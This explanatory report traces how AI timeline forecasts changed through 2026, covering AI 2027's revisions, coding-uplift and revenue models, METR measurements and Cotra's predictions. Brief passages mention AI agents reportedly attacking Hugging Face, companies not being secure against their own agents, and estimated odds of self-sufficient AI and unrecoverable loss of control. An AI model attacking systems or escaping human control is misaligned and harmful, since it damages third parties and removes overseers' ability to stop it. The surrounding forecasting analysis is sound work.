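Reporters were right that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later, but exaggerated the change by comparing different statistics. The scenario showed AGI in 2027 because that was about the year they thought most likely. Reporters compared this mode with the new model's output at median inputs, or with Kokotajlo's new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2028 in April 2025, so comparing medians gives a change of about two and a half years by January 2026.

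Comparing a modal year with a median can suggest a delay where there was none. In Lifland's version of the April benchmarks and gaps model, the modal year for SC was 2027 and the median was December 2028, more than a year apart within a single forecast. The two can also move by different amounts. When Lifland corrected that model in May, its median moved 15 months later, but 2027 remained the most likely year, now tied with 2028.

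Some articles also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The new model's website showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's. The site labeled the inputs as Lifland's, but the project has since made Kokotajlo's the default. It also added a paragraph to AI 2027's foreword to stress that the authors had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

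The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. But they had disclosed the difference at the launch, when co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and said the authors had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and would have been annoying to change.

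Lifland gave a similar account in episode 50 of AXRP. He said the scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. He also said the timelines forecast came late in the project and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The scenario's date therefore did not come from the model that critics later corrected, and the corrections weakened the published justification for 2027 more than the original reasons for choosing it.

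## Why the AI 2027 authors moved their dates earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. When Kokotajlo published his forecasts at the end of 2025, he had expected his next revision to move them earlier. The dates had moved later in 2025 mostly because of faults in the models, whereas the April change came mainly from new measurements of AI systems. In August the authors also began to use how much AI speeds up programmers to forecast automated coding. This speed-up is closer to what they want to know than a time horizon is, but 2026 estimates of it ranged from almost nothing to a factor of four.

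### Four changes in April

In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones stayed roughly the same, and nearly all of the lost time was time before AC. Kokotajlo's expected wait for AC fell from almost four years at the end of December to a little over two in April.

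The authors gave four main reasons. They switched to Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised set of tasks, on which the trend is steeper. They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Partly because of those two changes, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one.

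In a simplified calculation, the faster doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction in the wait. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour and doubles at a constant rate. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each and 50 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes 1.6 doublings and cuts the wait to 44 months. Lifland's revision supports the conclusion that the doubling time mattered most, because his date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's even though the update lists no change in the horizon he requires.

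Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts still differed by two years. When a reader asked why, Lifland replied on the AI Futures Project's blog by changing Kokotajlo's settings one at a time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the model's date for AC from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years then moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date Lifland's own settings gave. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model added only 14 months, presumably because it assumes growth speeds up as AC approaches. The 125-fold difference in the required horizon therefore adds little more than a year only if the model's assumptions about accelerating growth are right.

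Lifland sets a higher reliability requirement for AC than Kokotajlo does, and they measure the length of a project differently when many people work on it at once. Kokotajlo also argues that AC only has to improve fast enough for its time horizon to stay longer than the tasks it is given, so it doesn't need to handle every long task. Lifland said he didn't fully understand that argument. Apart from the model, Kokotajlo has a strong intuition, which Lifland doesn't share, that progress in coding agents will lead to AC in 2027 or 2028.

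Another reader questioned the milestone itself, arguing that two forecasters could disagree about whether AC had arrived and have no way to settle it. The reader said that no company will ever have to choose between losing its engineers and losing its AI, and that either loss would do great damage. One of the authors accepted the criticism but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. A third reader proposed comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which would at least be observable.

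The authors also cited some looser evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the authors respect were still predicting automated AI R&D sooner than the authors were. The authors gave these predictions only a little weight, arguing that they deserved some because if nobody at the companies had thought AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

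### Scoring the scenario against events

AI 2027 made detailed predictions, so it was also possible to estimate how far events were lagging behind them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. Their aggregate was about 65%. Different ways of averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want those to dominate the result.

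Progress relative to AI 2027's predictions varied widely between measures. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that matched the scenario's dates, but at 66% of the pace in a graph the authors had shared, which contained an error.

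Of the predictions the authors singled out, the one about AI's contribution to software research scored worst, at 17%. AI 2027 predates METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. One author explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that their estimate of AI's contribution in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. In a reply on Second Thoughts, an author said the low score mostly reflected this revised estimate. It had little to do with events in 2025, and they did not think AI's contribution was growing much more slowly than they had expected.

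To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the time that the scenario allowed:

date = start + (scenario's date − start) / pace

AI 2027, published at the start of April 2025, put its automated coding milestone at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching the milestone would take 2.7 years, until the end of 2027. But the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that with their model moved the date to mid-2028. The adjusted forecast put superintelligence in mid-2030, about two years after automated coding, compared with less than a year in the scenario.

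By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75% the formula gives mid-2027 for AC, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, and at 60% it gives early 2028. Neither date includes February's allowance for slower growth, which would add roughly half a year. The estimate rose partly because the authors had removed old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench had been one of the worst results.

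The other things the scenario got wrong about mid-2026 were mostly political and institutional. As far as the authors could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or concentrated its computing power. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the fictional leading company, since neither was safe from its own AI agents. The scenario was nearly right about Chinese models, which it placed about six months behind the best American ones. The authors found a gap of about seven months.

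### From time horizons to coding uplift

The authors wanted a measure that was less dependent than time horizons on the shape of the growth curve and on a guess at what AC requires. One of them had already commented under *Q1 2026 timelines update* that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a much better guide. They began using a coding uplift trend in August, although it was still far from solid.

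Since a coding uplift of 1 means no speed-up, the authors extrapolate the part above 1 and assume that it doubles at a constant rate:

wait = *D* × log₂[(*U*ₐ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

where *D* is the doubling time, *U*₀ is today's uplift and *U*ₐ is the uplift at which AC arrives. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for today's uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20 for AC. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in spring 2028.

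Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | Date for AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
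| Uplift is 1.2 and doubling time is 8 months | 6.6 | 53 months | January 2031 |

If Kokotajlo has overestimated the current speed-up fivefold, his date is wrong by only a year, because each halving of today's figure adds just one doubling to the wait. By contrast, a 60% longer doubling time makes the whole wait 60% longer.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin, coming from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The part above 1 rose twelvefold in about seven months, which is a doubling every two months. Mythos was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the forecasters dated it to when a model on that trend would have reached the same level, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because Lifland and Greenblatt both thought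 that uplift was growing more slowly.

The authors point out that exaggeration by the staff doesn't necessarily make this estimate wrong. If people always report three times the true gain, the doubling time is still right even though the level is too high. However, the Sonnet 4.5 figure was a median for 30 of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, while the Mythos figure was a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from the change of sample and statistic between the two surveys.

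The model also equates a large speed-up with not needing human engineers, an assumption that one reader of the August post questioned. If AI did 95% of a company's coding instantly and people had to do the rest, for example, the company would code 20 times faster, which is Kokotajlo's threshold for AC, but it still couldn't finish anything without its engineers. This objection applies less to the full AI Futures Model, which represents coding as tasks of varying difficulty and places AC at the point where AI alone can do all of them. The median uplift at that point is 32. Kokotajlo uses 20 in the short version because AI can also be less efficient than people at coding tasks, which the full model ignores.

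Uplift in the full model grows almost exponentially at first, then faster near AC as AI takes over the last human tasks. The August version also corrects double counting. The earlier code counted all of today's progress as human work, then added AI's help when projecting forward. Because AI already contributes to current progress, this made the projected date for AC too early.

### Revenue and the August dates

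The authors' other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. They compare revenue with Epoch AI's capabilities index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had AC.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected growth to slow and assumed five to seven times a year. In April one of them had noted that extending the trends in a straight line gave Anthropic revenue of $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and OpenAI only $60 billion, which was hard to believe because Anthropic had less computing power.

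Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company earns $50 billion a year and that AC corresponds to $1 trillion. If revenue grows sixfold a year, it reaches that threshold in 1.7 years, or in 2.3 years if AC corresponds to $3 trillion. The threshold is a guess, but at this growth rate tripling it adds only 0.6 years. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and the authors could allow for these only by judgement.

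Forecasts based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. The authors had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift values. The authors also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously steered towards their existing views. The agreement deserves some weight, but the three methods share assumptions about future computing power and software progress, so an error in those assumptions could make all three wrong.

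The authors gave uplift the most weight in a combined forecast. The dates were slightly earlier than in April, and the authors were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo moved the model's date for AC one month earlier because of the 75% pace. Lifland again moved his later, for the same reasons as in December, but by less than he had with the AI 2027 models because the new model had been tested more. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

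Halstead wondered whether alignment problems might delay AC. If companies can't trust what their AI produces, uplift may stop growing even as technical ability improves. He also cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research as a reason to expect AC sooner. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

The August post also changed what the dates mean. The authors now forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, though some authors had assumed there would be none. Anyone who expects regulation or a deliberate slowdown would therefore put the milestones later than these medians.

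### Measuring the speed-up

Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed. A randomised trial by METR (2026) found a much smaller speedup, and a survey found a much larger one. The trial, which began in August 2025, repeated an earlier METR trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new ones took 4% less, an uplift of about 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and the interval for the returning developers extends to a 38% saving, an uplift of 1.6. METR considered the results unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they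 didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

The trial's figures are also for late 2025. If uplift was 1.2 in November and the part above 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have been about 1.7 by August 2026, not far from Kokotajlo's 2. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives only about 1.1.

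People disagree partly because they mean different things by uplift. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work, which should fall between the other two. For example, a programmer might once have spent all her time on core code, where AI makes her 1.2 times faster. She now spends half her day on that and half on dashboards, which AI lets her build ten times faster. Without AI, one day's work would take her 5.6 days, so she could honestly report an uplift of 5.6. But the value of her work has risen by much less, because she never thought the dashboards were worth building by hand.

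METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings ranging from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. An AI judge read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff members and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The author regarded the results as a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially smaller.

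Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview has the same problem, because the company didn't initially explain what it meant by a fourfold gain in productivity. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* noted that answers to an earlier survey about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited METR's own finding that people are bad at judging how much they have sped up.

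### Greenblatt's answer to the fourfold figure

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interpreted the Mythos survey's figure to mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without AI. If he came to believe that, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AC from four years to about 1.3, and until AI R&D parity from five years to about 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already much closer to these milestones than he had thought. But he considered a 4x effect very unlikely, and his own low-confidence guess was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone.

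Speeding up the staff speeds up AI progress by less, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula for progress in AI research is

research speed = *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

where *L* is the speed-up of labour and *K* is the increase in computing power for experiments. He thinks about two thirds of AI progress comes from such research and one third from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With computing power held fixed, this gives the following.

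| Speed-up of labour | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 | about 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The exponents are uncertain enough to change the estimated speed-up substantially. Greenblatt finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. If staff work four times as fast, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast with 0.7.

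His guess agrees well with a public remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that coding models sped up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Those figures are much lower than the surveys gave, though Amodei was talking about total output rather than coding. But the increase amounts to a doubling every three to four months, close to the rate that the AI Futures Project derived from the surveys.

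Anthropic said in the Mythos system card that AI's contribution fell well short of a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace, and that doubling it would require about ten times the uplift it observed. Taken literally, that means making staff 40 times more productive. Greenblatt estimated that a productivity gain of about five times would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Model to require about eight. If Anthropic used a figure near 40 to decide when to worry, he wanted it to publish its reasoning.

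Anthropic also maintained that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos. It said it had interviewed the people responsible and confirmed that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI, but it couldn't publish the details (quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*). The post suggests more training compute as another likely cause. Neither explanation rules out a large speed-up once Anthropic's researchers had Mythos to work with.

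### What eight times as much code implies

Three months later Kwa (2026), first author on METR's original time-horizon paper, tried to avoid self-reports altogether. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research this implied if AI helped only with code. He wrote in his own name, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

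His simplest model is

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the gain in a researcher's total output, *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the gain is 2.83.

Kwa found that the estimated rise in researchers' total output depends surprisingly little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking of experiments to run. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, researchers should spend less time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to merge eight times as much code. In one such case, coding is 23 times faster and takes up only 17% of their time, which frees enough hours for other work to make total output 2.75 times as high. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend almost the whole day coding, coding is only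 about four times faster, and total output is about three times as high.

The share of time spent coding matters more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer among the people he asked. If the share were one third, the same formula would give exactly 2.

Useful code may also have grown less than total code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8, near the middle of that range, leaves 4.4. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the estimated gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing tools of little value, or coding because they have come to enjoy it. Kwa thought these effects would have to be very large to bring the gain below 2, and gave 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He noted that code per person had risen from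 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, too sharp a jump for more verbose code alone to explain.

Kwa's figure of a 2.5-fold labour speed-up is compatible with Anthropic's statement that its pace had not doubled. Under Greenblatt's formula, that speed-up makes research about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa was not reassured, because computing power was also tripling each year, so research could accelerate dramatically before AI's own contribution reached Anthropic's threshold.

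### The case that little has accelerated

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued in September 2026 that these speed-ups were not leading to runaway improvement. He accepted that AI was helping to improve itself, but calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case, which was that OpenAI's records of real research tasks showed its agents automating only short pieces of the process, that each further gain in capability should add less speed, and that there was no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made the related argument that progress had sped up but that each unit of it was costing more.

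The OpenAI data matter less for the uplift method than for time horizons, because the uplift method doesn't require AI to finish long tasks alone. An engineer can gain a lot from an agent that completes half of her three-hour tasks, if she can check its work quickly. Naam's claim that AI progress had not accelerated was a more direct challenge, but evidence against it appeared within about two months.

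### METR's report and the November revision

According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In April, the Mythos system card had described AI's contribution as well short of that level.

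Greenblatt's formula can roughly convert METR's estimate into a labour speed-up. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 4.2. That is slightly above the level at which Greenblatt said he would radically shorten his timelines. But at the low end of METR's range, with progress 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of about 1.75, close to what he already believed.

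Sceptics were also cautious because METR relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, and Anthropic had redacted so much of the public version that outsiders could not check the reasoning. Some argued that spending on computing power, which was growing even faster, was driving Anthropic's progress. METR's finding about training compute resolves part of that objection, but companies also use computing power for experiments and for running AI agents.

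The AI Futures Project responded by moving its dates earlier again. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but, unlike the project, put the chance of full AI R&D automation in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The project's forecast for full automation was therefore now earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. Mowshowitz thought many of the people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace in similar terms.

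## Cotra's short-range predictions and what happened to them

Ajeya Cotra was one of the forecasters who revised early. At the start of March 2026 she wrote that a prediction she had published seven weeks earlier already looked much too conservative. Many of her predictions cover a year or less, so they can be checked soon after she makes them, whereas nobody can yet score a median of 2030. She made the first of them at Open Philanthropy and the later ones at METR, and some of them were about METR's own time-horizon measurements.

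### A date in the early 2030s

In October 2025, Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that TED-AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s. That date marks the end of the window for AI-assisted alignment research more than its start. In the November 2023 dialogue, her median for AI able to replace almost all remote jobs was about 2036. The two milestones are similar, so her forecast seems to have moved a few years earlier, though "probably in the early 2030s" is too vague for a precise comparison.

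She joined METR between that interview and early March 2026. Her January predictions don't mention an employer but refer to METR's staff as "they", and in March she wrote that she now worked there. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), she was still on its staff in August, when she and Greenblatt helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

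### Third place and a large miss on revenue

In December 2024, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, entered a forecasting survey run by the website AI Digest. Entrants predicted what would happen in 2025 to five benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings for its models in four areas, AI companies' revenue, and public concern about technology. Cotra came third of 413, as Wiblin mentioned when he introduced her. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also counts 413 entrants and ranks Kokotajlo 41st, while Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* counts 421.

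She did this well with less information than most of the other entrants had. She entered a week before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, from 2% to about 24%. Two thirds of the entrants answered after the announcement.

Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but badly underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $17 billion a year by December 2025, but they were earning $30.5 billion. In her January 2026 review in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she pointed out that this reverses the usual complaint that AI improves faster on tests than in practical use.

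Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. The organisers gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Cotra thinks she simply multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, which must have been about 3.8. The same rate applied to $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, which is a fifth too low instead of almost half. The median entrant made much the same mistake, with a forecast of $16 billion.

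Cotra's third place is good evidence that she can forecast a year ahead, but weak evidence that her dates for the 2030s are right. Epoch AI found that entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can predict the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how long after reaching such scores AI will be able to replace researchers, and Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example.

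### What she expected by the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the last day of the year. Three of them extend existing trends.

| Measure | Level in January | Median for end of 2026 | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon METR has reported | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 154 | 169 | none given |
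| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |

The index forecast just adds a year of growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points. Cotra described her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, to match what she thought had happened in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the January figure. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

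She also gave probabilities for four much more extreme events.

| Event by the end of 2026 | Probability | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI R&D | 10% | The leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25% |
| TED-AI | 5% | AI pursues ambitious goals in any field better than the world's leading expert, at similar speed and cost |
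| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% | If all humans died, AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | 0.5% | AI systems operate under nobody's control, and even the US military could not stop them |

Cotra's definition of automation is easier to meet than Greenblatt's, which allows progress to slow by only about 5%. She imagined researchers setting broad goals that would take a human team years, and thousands of agents running the experiments by themselves. In January she thought firing the humans would nearly halt progress.

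The four probabilities mostly describe one sequence of events. The main way Cotra saw TED-AI arriving in 2026 was for AI R&D to be automated around the middle of the year and then accelerate very quickly. If nearly all of her 5% came from that route, she gave about even odds that automation in 2026 would lead to TED-AI by the end of the year, which would leave a window of only months. Loss of control would also require the resulting systems to be misaligned. She thought that most likely nothing very dramatic would happen in 2026.

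### From 24 hours to 100

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 50% time horizon rose from a little over five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a doubling roughly every two months.

Cotra, who was by then at METR, gave up her 24-hour forecast on 5 March. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

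She also worked out what she would have predicted in January with different doubling times. Starting from five hours, the horizon a year later is

*h* = 5 × 2^(12/*D*)

where *D* is the doubling time in months. The third column below has her results. The last column applies the same doubling times to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, counting from its release in early February.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | End of 2026, from 5 hours in January | End of 2026, from 12 hours in February |
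|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours | 35 hours |
| 118 days | since 2024 | 43 hours | 82 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | about 100 hours |

Cotra doesn't show a calculation for her 100 hours, but the last cell reproduces the figure almost exactly. Reaching it requires both the higher starting point and the shorter doubling time she describes.

She could have made most of this increase in January. Her rule of thumb of two doublings a year had given 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up. She later noticed that she should also have counted from Opus 4.5's release in November instead of from the start of January. With that correction and the 2025 doubling time, her January forecast would have been just under 70 hours. These two changes account for about one and a half of the two doublings between 24 hours and 100, and Opus 4.6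 accounts for the remaining half a doubling. But using the 2025 doubling time was a judgement call in January. Kokotajlo had argued a few weeks earlier that growth might return to its older rate, and Opus 4.6 was evidence that it had not yet done so.

The 100 hours is still a rough guess. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the same extrapolation gives a range of about 45 to 550 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. By her count, METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 usually had six attempts at each. It solved 14 of the tasks at least once, but only four on every attempt. The suite therefore has little room left to measure stronger agents.

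Cotra did not raise her 10% forecast for near-full automation. After she published it in January, several forecasters told her it seemed a little high, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does. Because of Opus 4.6, she concluded that 10% was about right after all. She thought automating research would take a surprising amount of progress in judgement and creativity, and was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled out 2026. The evidence that led her to quadruple her expected time horizon therefore had only a slight effect on her forecast for when AI could take over the research.

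### Long tasks that are bundles of short ones

Cotra also doubted that time horizons would mean much beyond a few weeks. A one-hour job such as fixing a bug is almost impossible to split between people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long job divides fairly well, and teams nearly always divide projects that take years of work. She suspected that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

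If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some would manage and divide the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep detailed notes. AI agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more of this record-keeping than people would tolerate.

This possibility could make the opening date earlier, because an Automated Coder would need a shorter horizon. Kokotajlo requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. If 80 hours were enough, an Automated Coder would need 4.6 fewer doublings and would arrive 16 months sooner at 3.5 months per doubling.

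Cotra thinks the idea probably won't work completely. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to work without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. Two months is about 330 working hours, still a much lower requirement than Kokotajlo's.

Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need instead of one person. One person might need ten hours to count every mention of a horse in *Anna Karenina*, but a few hundred people with a page each would finish in about a minute, so the task isn't hard in the way a ten-hour bug is. METR chose tasks that are difficult to split, and for those the two measures have been close so far. If the measures diverge for longer tasks, the usual time horizon, which is based on one person's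 time, could start to grow superexponentially without any sudden improvement in the agents. A critic of Greenblatt's work on easily checked software made a similar point.

### How much of this anyone can check

METR's task suite cannot show whether the time horizon reaches 100 hours, because its measurements are unreliable beyond 16 hours. In May, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, already above Cotra's 20th percentile of 15 hours. Cotra had expected in January that METR would need new tasks and that these would change what the time horizon measured, so a later measurement of 100 hours would be an imperfect test of her forecast.

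Agents' time horizons also depend on the type of work. In March, Cotra thought they already exceeded 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications, which fits Greenblatt's estimate of a month to several years. On OpenAI's own research tasks, they seem to be two or three hours, based on the company's records. Cotra's prediction was for tasks like METR's, which are less precisely specified than those software tasks but tidier than OpenAI's research tasks.

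Her other trend forecasts are easier to track. The AI Futures Project reported in August that Epoch AI's index was still rising by about 15 points a year, the rate she had assumed. Revenue may again be higher than she forecast. In April, straight-line trends implied that Anthropic and OpenAI would together be making $160 billion a year in revenue by December, well above her median for three companies, though the project doubted that the trends would hold.

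If 2026 ends without near-full automation, that will be only weak evidence against Cotra's 10% forecast, because she gave it a 90% chance of not happening. She had proposed better early signs in the October interview with 80,000 Hours, such as companies reporting the fraction of their code changes that AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed. A rise in that fraction would reflect both the agents' ability and how far staff had stopped checking the agents' work. She thought the clearest evidence would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but that this would come very late.

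### Ten tasks, scored in August

In January Cotra had also chosen five tasks she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she was about 80% sure it would not be able to do. She scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Field | Easier task | Result by August | Harder task | Result by August |
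|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a complex new card game | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as her favourites | Not done |
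| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Disputed |

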